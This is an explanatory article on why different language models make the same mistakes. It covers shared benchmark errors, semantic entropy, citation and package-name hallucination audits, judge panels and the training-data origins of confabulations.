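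Their third dataset used a scale of one to ten instead of answer options. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the pairs by hand. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated with one another at around 0.65. Part of this correlation must come from errors in the human ratings, because if a person rates a résumé too low, every model that rates it sensibly will appear to rate it too high.

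### The questions that 37 models missed

Bradley's main study used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which many questions have ten options. For each pair among 37 models, he took the questions that both had missed and calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which their agreement exceeded the level expected from random guessing. The lowest z-score was 2.97 and the median was 13.15, so every pair agreed more often than chance.

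A high z-score does not necessarily mean a high rate of agreement, because the score also grows with the number of questions. The median pair had about 4,600 shared errors on ten-option questions, so a score of 13 corresponds to agreement only about six points above chance. The Hugging Face models were about 30 points above chance on questions of the same kind. The reason for the difference is unclear. Many of the Hugging Face models are variants of the same base models, but the 7.6-point effect of shared architecture is too small to explain it. It would be unwise to quote either figure as the typical rate for language models.

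All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, out of more than 12,000. For each of these, Bradley measured what share of the models had chosen the most popular wrong answer. Random guessing would give a share of about 23%, or eight or nine models. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, which implies an average of about 61%, or 23 models.

The 23% baseline is higher than the one in nine expected for any particular wrong option, because some option always comes out ahead by luck. The difference is much larger with fewer models and options. If five models guess at random among three wrong options, the most popular one gets 56% of the choices on average. *ADAGE* reports that even in Amharic, where the models' accuracy was close to chance, more than 50% of wrong answers went to the most popular wrong option, and compares this with 33%. Unless many models missed each question,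 luck could account for most of that difference.

On seven of the 160 questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. Bradley found that six of the seven were flawed, because either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. He considers such flaws uncommon in the test as a whole, but near-unanimous agreement on an answer marked wrong is a good reason to check the key.

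### Whether the question or the models cause the agreement

Even when the answer key is correct, a multiple-choice exam offers every model the same wrong answers, and a good examiner makes at least one of them tempting. Two models may then choose the same wrong answer because the question misleads almost anyone.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared models with students on 3,202 questions, using data on how often students chose each option. When Llama and Qwen models were wrong, they tended to pick the wrong answer that students picked most often. The probabilities that models gave to wrong options correlated moderately (0.28 to 0.37) with how often students chose them. Some of the shared errors are therefore common human mistakes. The models may have learned them from human writing, or the wording of the question may mislead people and models in the same way.

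Who wrote a wrong option also affects how often models choose it. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), 17 models answered 896 questions with three wrong options each, one written by a human expert and two by Alibaba's model Qwen3-VL-32B. The expert's option attracted 22% of the wrong answers, and each of the model's options about 39%. Models related to Qwen3-VL-32B were about as likely to avoid the expert's option as the others were. This overall preference barely changes the baseline, since two unrelated models would choose the same option 35% of the time when both are wrong, instead of 33%. Preferences on individual questions could be much stronger, which would raise chance agreement more.

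Models don't always converge on the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, the models' wrong answers were spread roughly evenly over the options, including those designed to be tempting. A preference for certain answer letters is not a general explanation for convergence. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found such a preference across 24 models, but the result depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

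Tieman and Markou provide the best available correction for the fact that some wrong options are more tempting than others. They tested 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, and used the other models' answers to adjust for how tempting each wrong option was. After this adjustment, the average score for shared errors was about 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. It ranged from 0.17 for the pairs whose free-text writing was most similar in structure to 0.09 for the least similar. Pairs of models therefore share more errors than the rest of the group would predict, but the excess is much smaller than the raw agreement rates suggest.

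The correction also removes mistakes that all the models learned in training. Comparing models with people on the same questions would help to identify these mistakes, since a wrong answer that most models but few people choose is more likely to reflect something the models share. Invented package names avoid part of the problem because nobody gives the model a list to choose from. The 104 shared names are therefore better evidence of convergence than a 60% agreement rate on an exam, though some of the programming prompts may have suggested the names.

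## Whether repetition or agreement is a sign of truth

Models often share wrong answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of truth than it seems. Many tools for detecting confabulations still rely on agreement, usually among several answers from the same model. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the capital of France. A model that has learned the answer will give Paris every time, while one that hasn't may give Naples, then Rome, then Berlin.

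Repetition is stronger evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers rarely repeat. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the model repeats right answers 90% of the time when the user asks again. If it repeats wrong answers only 10% of the time, a repeated answer has a 90% chance of being right. If it repeats wrong answers 60% of the time, that chance is 60%, not much better than the original 50%.

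### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word for word would not work well, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compare meanings. They sample ten answers to a question at temperature 1, then use a language model to group them. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

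SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. The full version calculates p(c) from the probabilities the model gave the answers. A simpler version uses each group's share of the ten answers and works almost as well.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, there is one group with a probability of 1, and SE = −1 × ln 1 = 0. If five answers say one thing and five say another, SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Ten different answers give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. The formula doesn't take into account whether the answers are true, so ten identical wrong answers also score 0, and an even split scores 0.69 whether one of the two answers is right or neither is.

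In tests on trivia, science and arithmetic questions with models from 2023, semantic entropy was a fairly good guide to errors. Given one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher entropy 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For entropy based on exact wording, the figure was 69%. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, Llama 2 70B gave four different functions in four answers, which is the kind of guessing the method can detect.

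Answers can also vary without any of them being wrong. When the same model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. All were correct, but the grouping step put them in separate groups, so the entropy was high. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't help with consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data.

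### References that several models give

The best evidence that agreement is a sign of truth comes from a study of academic references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on about a hundred topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, running each prompt three times. The models were small and mid-sized, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral, and had no search tools. Naser looked up all 69,557 resulting references in three scholarly databases.

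| Number of models that gave the title | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three | 91.8% |
| Four | 92.1% |
| Five or more | 97% |

Of all titles that three or more models gave, 95.6% matched a real work. Titles that a single model gave in at least two of its three runs matched a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for titles it gave in only one. Naser's explanation is that a real paper leaves a stable trace in the training data, while an invented title comes from random sampling and changes from run to run.

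These figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. Naser scored each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted it as real if it scored at least 80. Suppose a model cites "Attention Is All You Need" as "Attention Is All We Need". The two titles share four of six distinct words, which is worth 40 points. If the authors and year are right, the reference scores 80 and passes, but a wrong year would lower the score to 60 and make it count as a hallucination.

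Many of the references that failed were real works with errors in them. Of the 29,028 failures, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had a model with web search check 75 references from that range, and 71 were real. Another 31% scored between 50 and 64, which Naser classes as corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall failure rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. The chance that a title given by only one model refers to something real is therefore much higher than 16.5%.

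Counting exact titles also misses some of the convergence. If one model writes "Attention Is All We Need" and another writes "Attention Is What You Need", both have distorted the same paper's title, but the audit counts two separate titles from one model each, so errors look more scattered than they are. Grouping similar titles before counting would show how often models distort the same title.

A more serious problem is that some of the prompts supplied a list of candidate papers and told the model to choose five. Models that choose from the same list will agree on its titles, and those titles will be real if the listed papers are. The published figures seem to include these answers. The failure rate was 55.0% when prompts asked for seminal papers and 74.1% when they asked for recent ones, but 41.7% for all references. The overall rate can be lower than both only if it includes a third group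 with a much lower failure rate. Without the supplied lists, the match rates for shared and repeated titles would probably be lower. Naser has released the data, so other researchers could check this.

Models are also more likely to agree on famous papers. The typical matched reference had several hundred citations or more, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. A title that only one model gives may belong to a real paper that few people cite.

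Even with these problems, invented references probably recur less often than real ones. The repeated package names don't contradict this, because Churilov's list of 104 contains only names that turned out not to exist. It leaves out the real packages that the five models also had in common, so it can't show how reliable their agreement was.

### Wrong answers that don't vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that repetition cannot expose. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. If all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong, they called this a self-consistent error.

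In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that vary between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Asking again therefore catches a smaller share of the larger models' errors. The models date from 2024, and the tests used a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers more repeatable than the usual setting of 1, so the share could be quite different in current chatbots.

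When the only errors in the test were self-consistent ones, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one between 36% and 54% of the time, about as often as guessing or less. For errors that varied, the figure was 82% to 92%. The poor result follows almost directly from the definition, because when all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the entropy is close to 0, and a right answer can't score much lower. The test confirms that semantic entropy misses these errors, but it doesn't show how much that matters in practice.

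Whether repetition is a sign of truth depends on how often answers with zero entropy, where the model's repeated answers all agree, are wrong. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Semantic Energy* on two sets of factual questions. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 44% of such answers were wrong on the Chinese set and 25% on the English one. For a larger model from Baidu, the figures were 23% and 14%. An answer that a small model repeats every time can therefore still have a substantial chance of being wrong.

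Ma and colleagues' alternative uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Two candidate tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get the same probabilities as two with scores of 12 and 11, so the conversion discards the overall level of the scores. They treat a high level as a sign that the model was trained on enough relevant data. Among answers with zero entropy, this measure ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 59% to 67% of the time, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to act on.

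High agreement was no better a sign of truth in Ding's study of GPT-4.1, which collected 50 answers to each question on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam with four answer options. The model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. The correlation between consistency and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across the GPT-4.1 models and the study's two tests. It was higher on competition mathematics, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA.

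Some of this agreement on wrong answers is a side effect of counting votes, since one answer always comes out ahead. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) attributes essentially all such agreement in open-weight models to this effect. But its tests used hard mathematics and science questions, and vote counting can't explain 16 identical wrong answers to an open question.

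### Asking a second model

Self-consistent errors mostly differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This seems hard to reconcile with the multiple-choice exams, where two models that are both wrong may agree 60% of the time.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different questions. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% also covers questions that Llama answered correctly. If Llama got half of that larger set wrong, for example, it made the same consistent error on about 19% of the questions that both missed. The 9.6% also includes only errors that Llama repeated in all its samples, so a question didn't count if Llama gave the same wrong answer in 12 samples out of 16.

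The rest of the difference probably comes from the questions. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions, which allow far more wrong answers than a four-option exam, so even 9.6% is far more than chance would produce.

In a more direct comparison, *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave the same problems to a panel of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Moonshot AI and measured how often the whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer.

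| Test | Kind of answer | Panel agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | Whole number | 0% |
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Open | 1.4% |
| GPQA | Four options | 3.0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | Open | 4.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 14.3% |

A multiple-choice test had the highest rate, as expected, but the olympiad problems had a higher rate than GPQA even though they aren't multiple-choice. The results for the two multiple-choice tests also look unreliable. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of GPQA questions and 46% of MMLU-Pro questions. Yet Ding found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a member of the panel, answered 63% of a sample of GPQA questions correctly. The automatic grading may therefore have counted some correct answers as shared errors.

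On difficult mathematics, a panel's answer was right more often than the answer one model repeated most. Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Its most common answer was correct on 11 problems. The panel's answer was correct on 17, which were all the problems that Qwen3-235B had solved at least once in its 12 attempts. On GPQA, the panel's advantage was under three percentage points, too small to rule out chance.

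A second model can help even without answering the question. Tan and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is wrong. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B, which had written the answers, ranked its self-consistent errors correctly 82.5% of the time on science questions. When the researchers passed the answers through Llama 3.1 70B and added a probe on its activity, the figure rose to 87.9%. Adding a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters instead raised it to 84.5%. The second model's activity must therefore contain some information about the error that the first probe couldn't extract. The method needs labelled examples and access to the models' internals, so it suits developers more than ordinary users.

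### Majority votes

If different models made unrelated errors, a vote among many of them would be very accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested such a vote with 15 models and 305 four-option questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The paper attributes this result to shared errors, since models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

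The 87% is hard to interpret without a chance baseline. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would average 67%, because they would match a third of the time and split evenly otherwise. Some questions also made the same mistake likely. Several of the hardest depended on a document missing from the prompt, or had "both" or "none of the above" as the right answer, and the models tended to pick a more concrete option.

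The vote is clearer evidence of shared errors. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, so if their errors were independent, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time. The vote was right only 84.3% of the time. But the benchmark's conclusion that voting "does not help" is too strong, since the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and would help someone who didn't know which model was best.

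The benchmark also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. This doesn't follow, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Agreement among models used as judges is also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Developers often use several models to decide which of two responses is better, and keep the examples on which most of them agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten such judges, built from five small open models, provided only as much information as 3.5 judges with unrelated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two of these models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they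 would be by chance.

Wrong labels could account for much of that correlation, because judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong on the same mislabeled examples. Suppose that 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and that each judge also makes independent mistakes on 4% of the examples. The judges would then appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had a small effect, but they tested this on the ten weaker judges. Those judges are wrong on more than a third of examples, so a few bad labels make little difference.

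Adding different models to a panel makes its errors less alike but doesn't always make its verdict better. Hossain and colleagues doubled the amount of independent information by adding five small open models to six leading ones, but the enlarged panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. A minority can be right, especially on specialized questions. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) therefore trains a system on labelled examples to learn when to follow the majority, and describes agreement as "neither necessary nor sufficient for correctness".

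### When to ask again, ask another model or look it up

Asking the same model again is most useful when the answer changes, because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. The test only works in a new conversation and at a temperature above 0. A few repetitions are usually enough. Ding found that stopping once the answers had settled used 60% fewer samples than always collecting 50, with the same error rate. Once several answers match, further samples do little to distinguish a correct answer from an error the model always makes.

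A second model can catch some of those stable errors if it answers an open question without seeing the first answer. Agreement on something specific, such as a full title, is far stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question. Agreement is much weaker evidence where both models could have learned the same mistake, as with popular misconceptions, or where the question suggests an answer. If the models disagree, the generally more accurate one is more likely to be right, and adding weaker models and taking a vote may make the result worse.

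Looking the matter up is the only one of the three checks whose result depends on the facts rather than on what models have learned. It is often also the quickest way to check a package, a paper or a law. The source has to be independent of the models, and an ordinary web page may not be, now that some publishers present invented experts as real people.

The user also has to read the source. In the Colombian study, an automated judge classified 5,140 legal citations from the models' written answers. It rated 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as pointing to a real law that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% as referring to a law that didn't exist. Checking only that each law exists would have caught about one in thirty of the bad citations.

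## How different models arrive at the same wrong name

Suppose a programmer asks a language model for Python code that reads Zorb files, an imaginary format that no package supports. If the model writes `pip install`, it has to put a name after it, and that name is unlikely to be a random string.

### Filling the gap

A package name nearly always follows `pip install`, and the question was about Zorb files, so the model gives most of the probability to names that a Zorb package might have. By convention, Python package names are short and usually lowercase, and many add `py` or `python` before the subject or a word like `parser` after it. That leaves a few likely candidates, perhaps `zorb`, `pyzorb`, `python-zorb` and `zorb-parser`, and the sampler picks one.

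The model calculates one probability for each possible next token, which reflects the context and the conventions together, so it doesn't go through these steps in order. But a model can get the kind and form of a name right even when it has no real name to supply. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for references on 144 research topics. When the prompt also required papers from a particular range of years, usually recent ones, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that matched a real paper fell from 38% to 12%, and GPT-4o's fell from 24% to 2%. Yet the references still looked complete, and only 1.5% of Claude's and 0.1% of GPT-4o's had a year outside the range. The automatic check was inconclusive for about half of these references. When the researchers looked up 35 such references from across the study, they found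 that four were real and 16 were fabricated, but couldn't determine whether the other 15 were real.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three titles are wrong, but each would suit a computer scientist who works on machine learning. They are similar in kind and style but differ in wording.

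### Why a model guesses at all

Kalai works at OpenAI, and the paper's main subject is why models guess instead of admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with what they consider an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are false ones drawn at random. Any language model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

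error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers to a question and |E| is the number of false ones. For a birthday, the valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures how far off the model's probabilities are overall. It is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling them. Because both terms are small, if a model misjudges 10% of the statements in the test, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false.

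Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't judge one it has never seen. To estimate how many of these unseen facts there are, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing that counts the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Similarly, if a birdwatcher has seen many of the species on her list only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

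This applies to models fresh from pretraining. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" but often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the model does better to abstain.

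An earlier experiment supports the point about scoring. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B on four-option questions that it could also decline to answer. The model gained two points for a right answer and lost three for a wrong one. When it also lost three points for declining, it guessed on questions it knew little about, which was sensible because a random guess loses only 1.75 points on average. When there was no penalty for declining, it increasingly declined.

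The theorem sets a minimum for the total probability of wrong answers, but it doesn't determine which wrong answer a model gives. A model that answers "1 January" whenever it doesn't know a birthday and a model that picks a date at random will both be wrong about 364 times in 365. But two models that answer "1 January" will always agree, while two that pick at random will agree once in 365 tries. For facts without a pattern, the theory treats the right answer as a random draw from the possible ones, so no guess is better than any other. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates.

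Many real packages combine `py` with a subject, so `pyzorb` is a reasonable guess. Models that have learned this pattern equally well will all give the name a fairly high probability. Two models can therefore converge on the same wrong name because both have learned something true about package names in general.

### How often two guesses coincide

How often two models agree depends on how they divide the probability among the candidates. Suppose two models give the four Zorb names these probabilities, and treat each name as a single draw:

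| Name | Model A | Model B | Chance that both pick it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `zorb` | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| `pyzorb` | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| `python-zorb` | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| `zorb-parser` | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

At temperature 1, the models will give the same name 38% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of `zorb` rises to about 0.86 for model A and 0.69 for model B, and the models give the same name about 62% of the time. At temperature 0, they always give the same name.

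If two models instead sample from the same thousand equally likely paper titles, their titles will match 0.1% of the time (1,000 × 0.001²). Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doesn't change this rate, because equal probabilities stay equal.

Package names probably converge more than paper titles mainly because a package name may need only one or two choices, while two titles match only if the models agree on every word. The package and reference audits used different models and methods, so it is hard to say how large the difference is.

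Models can give the same wrong title when one answer is much more familiar than the rest. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, gave GPT-4o a link to a paper and asked for a summary, without letting it search the web. It described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous machine-learning paper from 2014, although the link led to a different paper. The digits in the link included the year and month of posting. When the researchers kept similar digits and replaced the rest of the prompt with random words, GPT-4o still named the Adam paper. That paper is real, so this is a misattribution rather than an invented title, but it shows that a model can produce a very familiar answer from very little context.

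A name needs a much higher probability to appear in every run of one model than to match another model's answer occasionally. For a name to have even odds of appearing in all ten runs, its probability per run, p, must satisfy p¹⁰ = 0.5, which gives about 0.93. Model A's most likely name, with a probability of 0.6, would appear in all ten only 0.6% of the time, rising to 21% at temperature 0.5. Many of the invented packages that appeared in every run of the 2024 study must therefore have had probabilities around 0.9 or higher at the settings used.

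By contrast, several models can invent the same name even if each is very unlikely to produce it on any one prompt, as long as the name suits many prompts. If a name has a 1% chance of appearing on each of 300 prompts, a model has a 95% chance of producing it at least once, and five such models have a 78% chance of all producing it. In Churilov's study, the 104 names that all five models invented came up an average of about five times per model, so some of them may have been shared for this reason.

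### Errors in shared training text

Two models may favour the same wrong name because both learned from text that contains it. The best-documented case involves a phrase rather than a package. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the history of "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. It seems to have arisen when someone scanned two papers from the 1950s and the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase turned up again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

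The researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the meaningless phrase, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 produced it too, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. From what is public about these models' training data, the researchers concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It supplied over 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, according to Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*. Many other companies also train on Common Crawl, and Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* suggests that this is why a model from Anthropic makes the same mistake.

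The test's snippets came from the papers where the error began, so a model could pass by having memorized the damaged text, even if its answers to ordinary questions about microscopes might never include the technique. The route through Common Crawl is an inference, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its full training data.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) searched training text for package names that eight models had invented. It found 38% of OLMo's invented names (28 of 73) in its training data, which is public. For the other models, the researchers had to search public collections that the developers may have used, and they found between 42% and 72% of the names. In the matches that the researchers read, the name often referred to something else, such as a file in the programmer's own project, a class inside another package or part of a program in another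 language.

Some of these names, such as `rest_framework` and `win32com`, are the correct import names for the packages `djangorestframework` and `pywin32`. Ravichander and colleagues had looked up import names on PyPI instead of package names, the same mistake that inflated Churilov's early count. Correct import names are common in programmers' code, so including them raises the share of "invented" names found in training text.

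Sun and colleagues looked for a closer link between training text and inventions. They first identified the words in a prompt that did most to trigger an invention. If s is a set of words in the prompt and o is the invention, they define the association as

Ψ = log [P(o in the answer, given s in the prompt) / P(o in the answer)]

Adding "He never watched the Lion King" to a text about a singer made OLMo more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film. If his name appeared in 1% of all answers but in 20% of answers to prompts that mentioned the film, the ratio would be 20 and Ψ, its natural logarithm, would be about 3. When the researchers kept only the half of a programming prompt most strongly associated with an invented package and replaced the rest with other text, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model still produced the same package 47.5% of the time.

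They then searched the training data of OLMo 7B. Across several kinds of prompt, the more often documents with the trigger words also contained the invention, the more reliably those words produced it (a correlation of 0.72). This is better evidence than finding a name somewhere in the corpus, but it comes from one small model. They also didn't retrain the model without those documents to see whether the inventions disappeared.

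Some confabulations have little basis in the training text. Ravichander and colleagues asked models about famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. For three models, they took 100 cases in which the model described such a meeting and searched for documents that mentioned both people, but rarely found any. The prompt supplied the names and the false premise, and the models needed only a general idea of what happens when famous people meet.

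### Naming rules and near misses

Several models can produce the same wrong name by following a naming rule, even if nobody has ever written that name down. The shared Ember names are an example. `@ember/service` looks like an ordinary npm package because many organizations publish packages under names of that form, but it can't be installed separately. Churilov suggests two likely reasons for the shared names: models extend the convention to install commands, and their training text overlaps. Four names out of 104 illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

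Churilov also suggests that models invent more packages in Python than in JavaScript because Python's conventions are looser and allow more combinations. Looser conventions should also spread the guesses over more names and make them coincide less, but all five models shared a larger proportion of the distinct Python inventions (88 of 1,746, or 5.0%) than of the JavaScript ones (16 of 536, or 3.0%). The comparison is rough because the models invented Python packages much more often, which may have given each name more chances to appear in all five models' output.

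Zheng and colleagues report seemingly stronger evidence about naming rules in Rust. Excluding module names, 33% of the invented crate names lacked a hyphen that the nearest real name has, as with `httpresponse` for `http-response`. They attribute this to models favouring a different naming style. But their other examples include `tokentree` and `servicebuilder`, which look like lowercase versions of `TokenTree` and `ServiceBuilder`, the names of types in Rust libraries. These may be correct references to types that the parser mistook for crates, in which case they aren't evidence of how models invent names.

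Models can also borrow a name from another programming language or system. Zheng and colleagues found that 39% of the non-module names that appeared more than ten times clearly came from elsewhere, such as `winuser` from the Windows programming interface. Different models could easily borrow the same name, since they all learn from code in many languages. In the 2024 study, fewer than a tenth of the distinct Python names that models invented were real JavaScript names.

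Near misses of real names should converge for a similar reason. If a package called `zorb-tools` did exist, two models that had half learned the name might both write `zorb-tool`. The real name supplies most of the letters, and there are only a few natural ways to get it slightly wrong. Just over half of Churilov's shared names are one edit away from the name of a registered package, which fits this explanation, even if some of the matches are coincidences.

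The Rust figures on near misses are much less useful. Zheng and colleagues found that 86% of the non-module inventions were within five edits of a real crate, but five edits can turn `serde`, a popular crate, into any other five-letter name.

### When a familiar answer beats the right one

A model may also give a wrong name even though it has learned the right one. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. In their example, the model must decide whether a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The phrase "special relativity" is so strongly associated with Einstein that the model may choose him despite the "not". Across eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek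 models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. The models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

Hu and colleagues explain this with a formula in which the odds of the familiar wrong answer grow with how much more common its association is in the training data. The formula assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. A model that ignores the decisive fact will obviously fall back on what is familiar, so the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion and is less convincing than the experiments.

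If models learn from similar text, the same answers should be familiar to them, which would lead them to give the same wrong answers. These experiments can't test that, because when there are only two options, any two models that are wrong must agree. They do show that a strong association affects some models more than others. In a second test, with 500 everyday choices such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, the models had to avoid a tempting but impractical option. Gemini got 3.6% of the questions wrong and DeepSeek 36.4%.

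Ravichander and colleagues found something similar with US senators. Models often named the wrong university for a senator, although the text the researchers searched commonly included a Wikipedia article with the right one. The models may not have learned the fact from that article, so this is weaker evidence than asking them about it directly.

### Defaults and inventions learned in post-training

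Post-training can also teach a model which guess to make. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice exam questions, arranged so that the right answer was B or C whenever the model knew little about the question. On new questions it knew little about, the model divided its guesses between B and C. When all four letters were equally common in the training examples, it spread its guesses over all four. If a model can't connect a question with its answer, it can still reduce its training error by learning which answers such questions usually have. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess".

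Developers who train on similar examples could give their models similar defaults. But these defaults don't depend on the question, so they can't explain a name like `pyzorb`, which takes a word from the question. They are more likely to affect the form of an answer, such as whether the model offers a specific name or admits that it doesn't know one.

Reinforcement learning can make a model repeat its own confabulations. In a common version of the method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer, so false statements in the reasoning before a correct answer become more likely too. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, collected such statements from six open models during training and turned each one into a four-option question.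 Later versions of the model chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often than the version from just before the statement appeared. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the rise was only 0.17 points.

Even statements that the model had retracted in the same reasoning became about as memorable as the others. The effect is modest, and choosing a statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, though the model also became more likely to produce the statements. The effect should mainly make each model repeat itself more. Each model learns its own inventions, so two models would become more alike only if they already tended to invent the same things.

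### Why the causes are hard to separate

Some evidence supports each explanation for the shared package names, but no one has measured how much each contributes. In Churilov's study, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had by far the most similar lists of invented names, and he concludes that he can't tell whether they learned from the same text or merely follow similar naming patterns.

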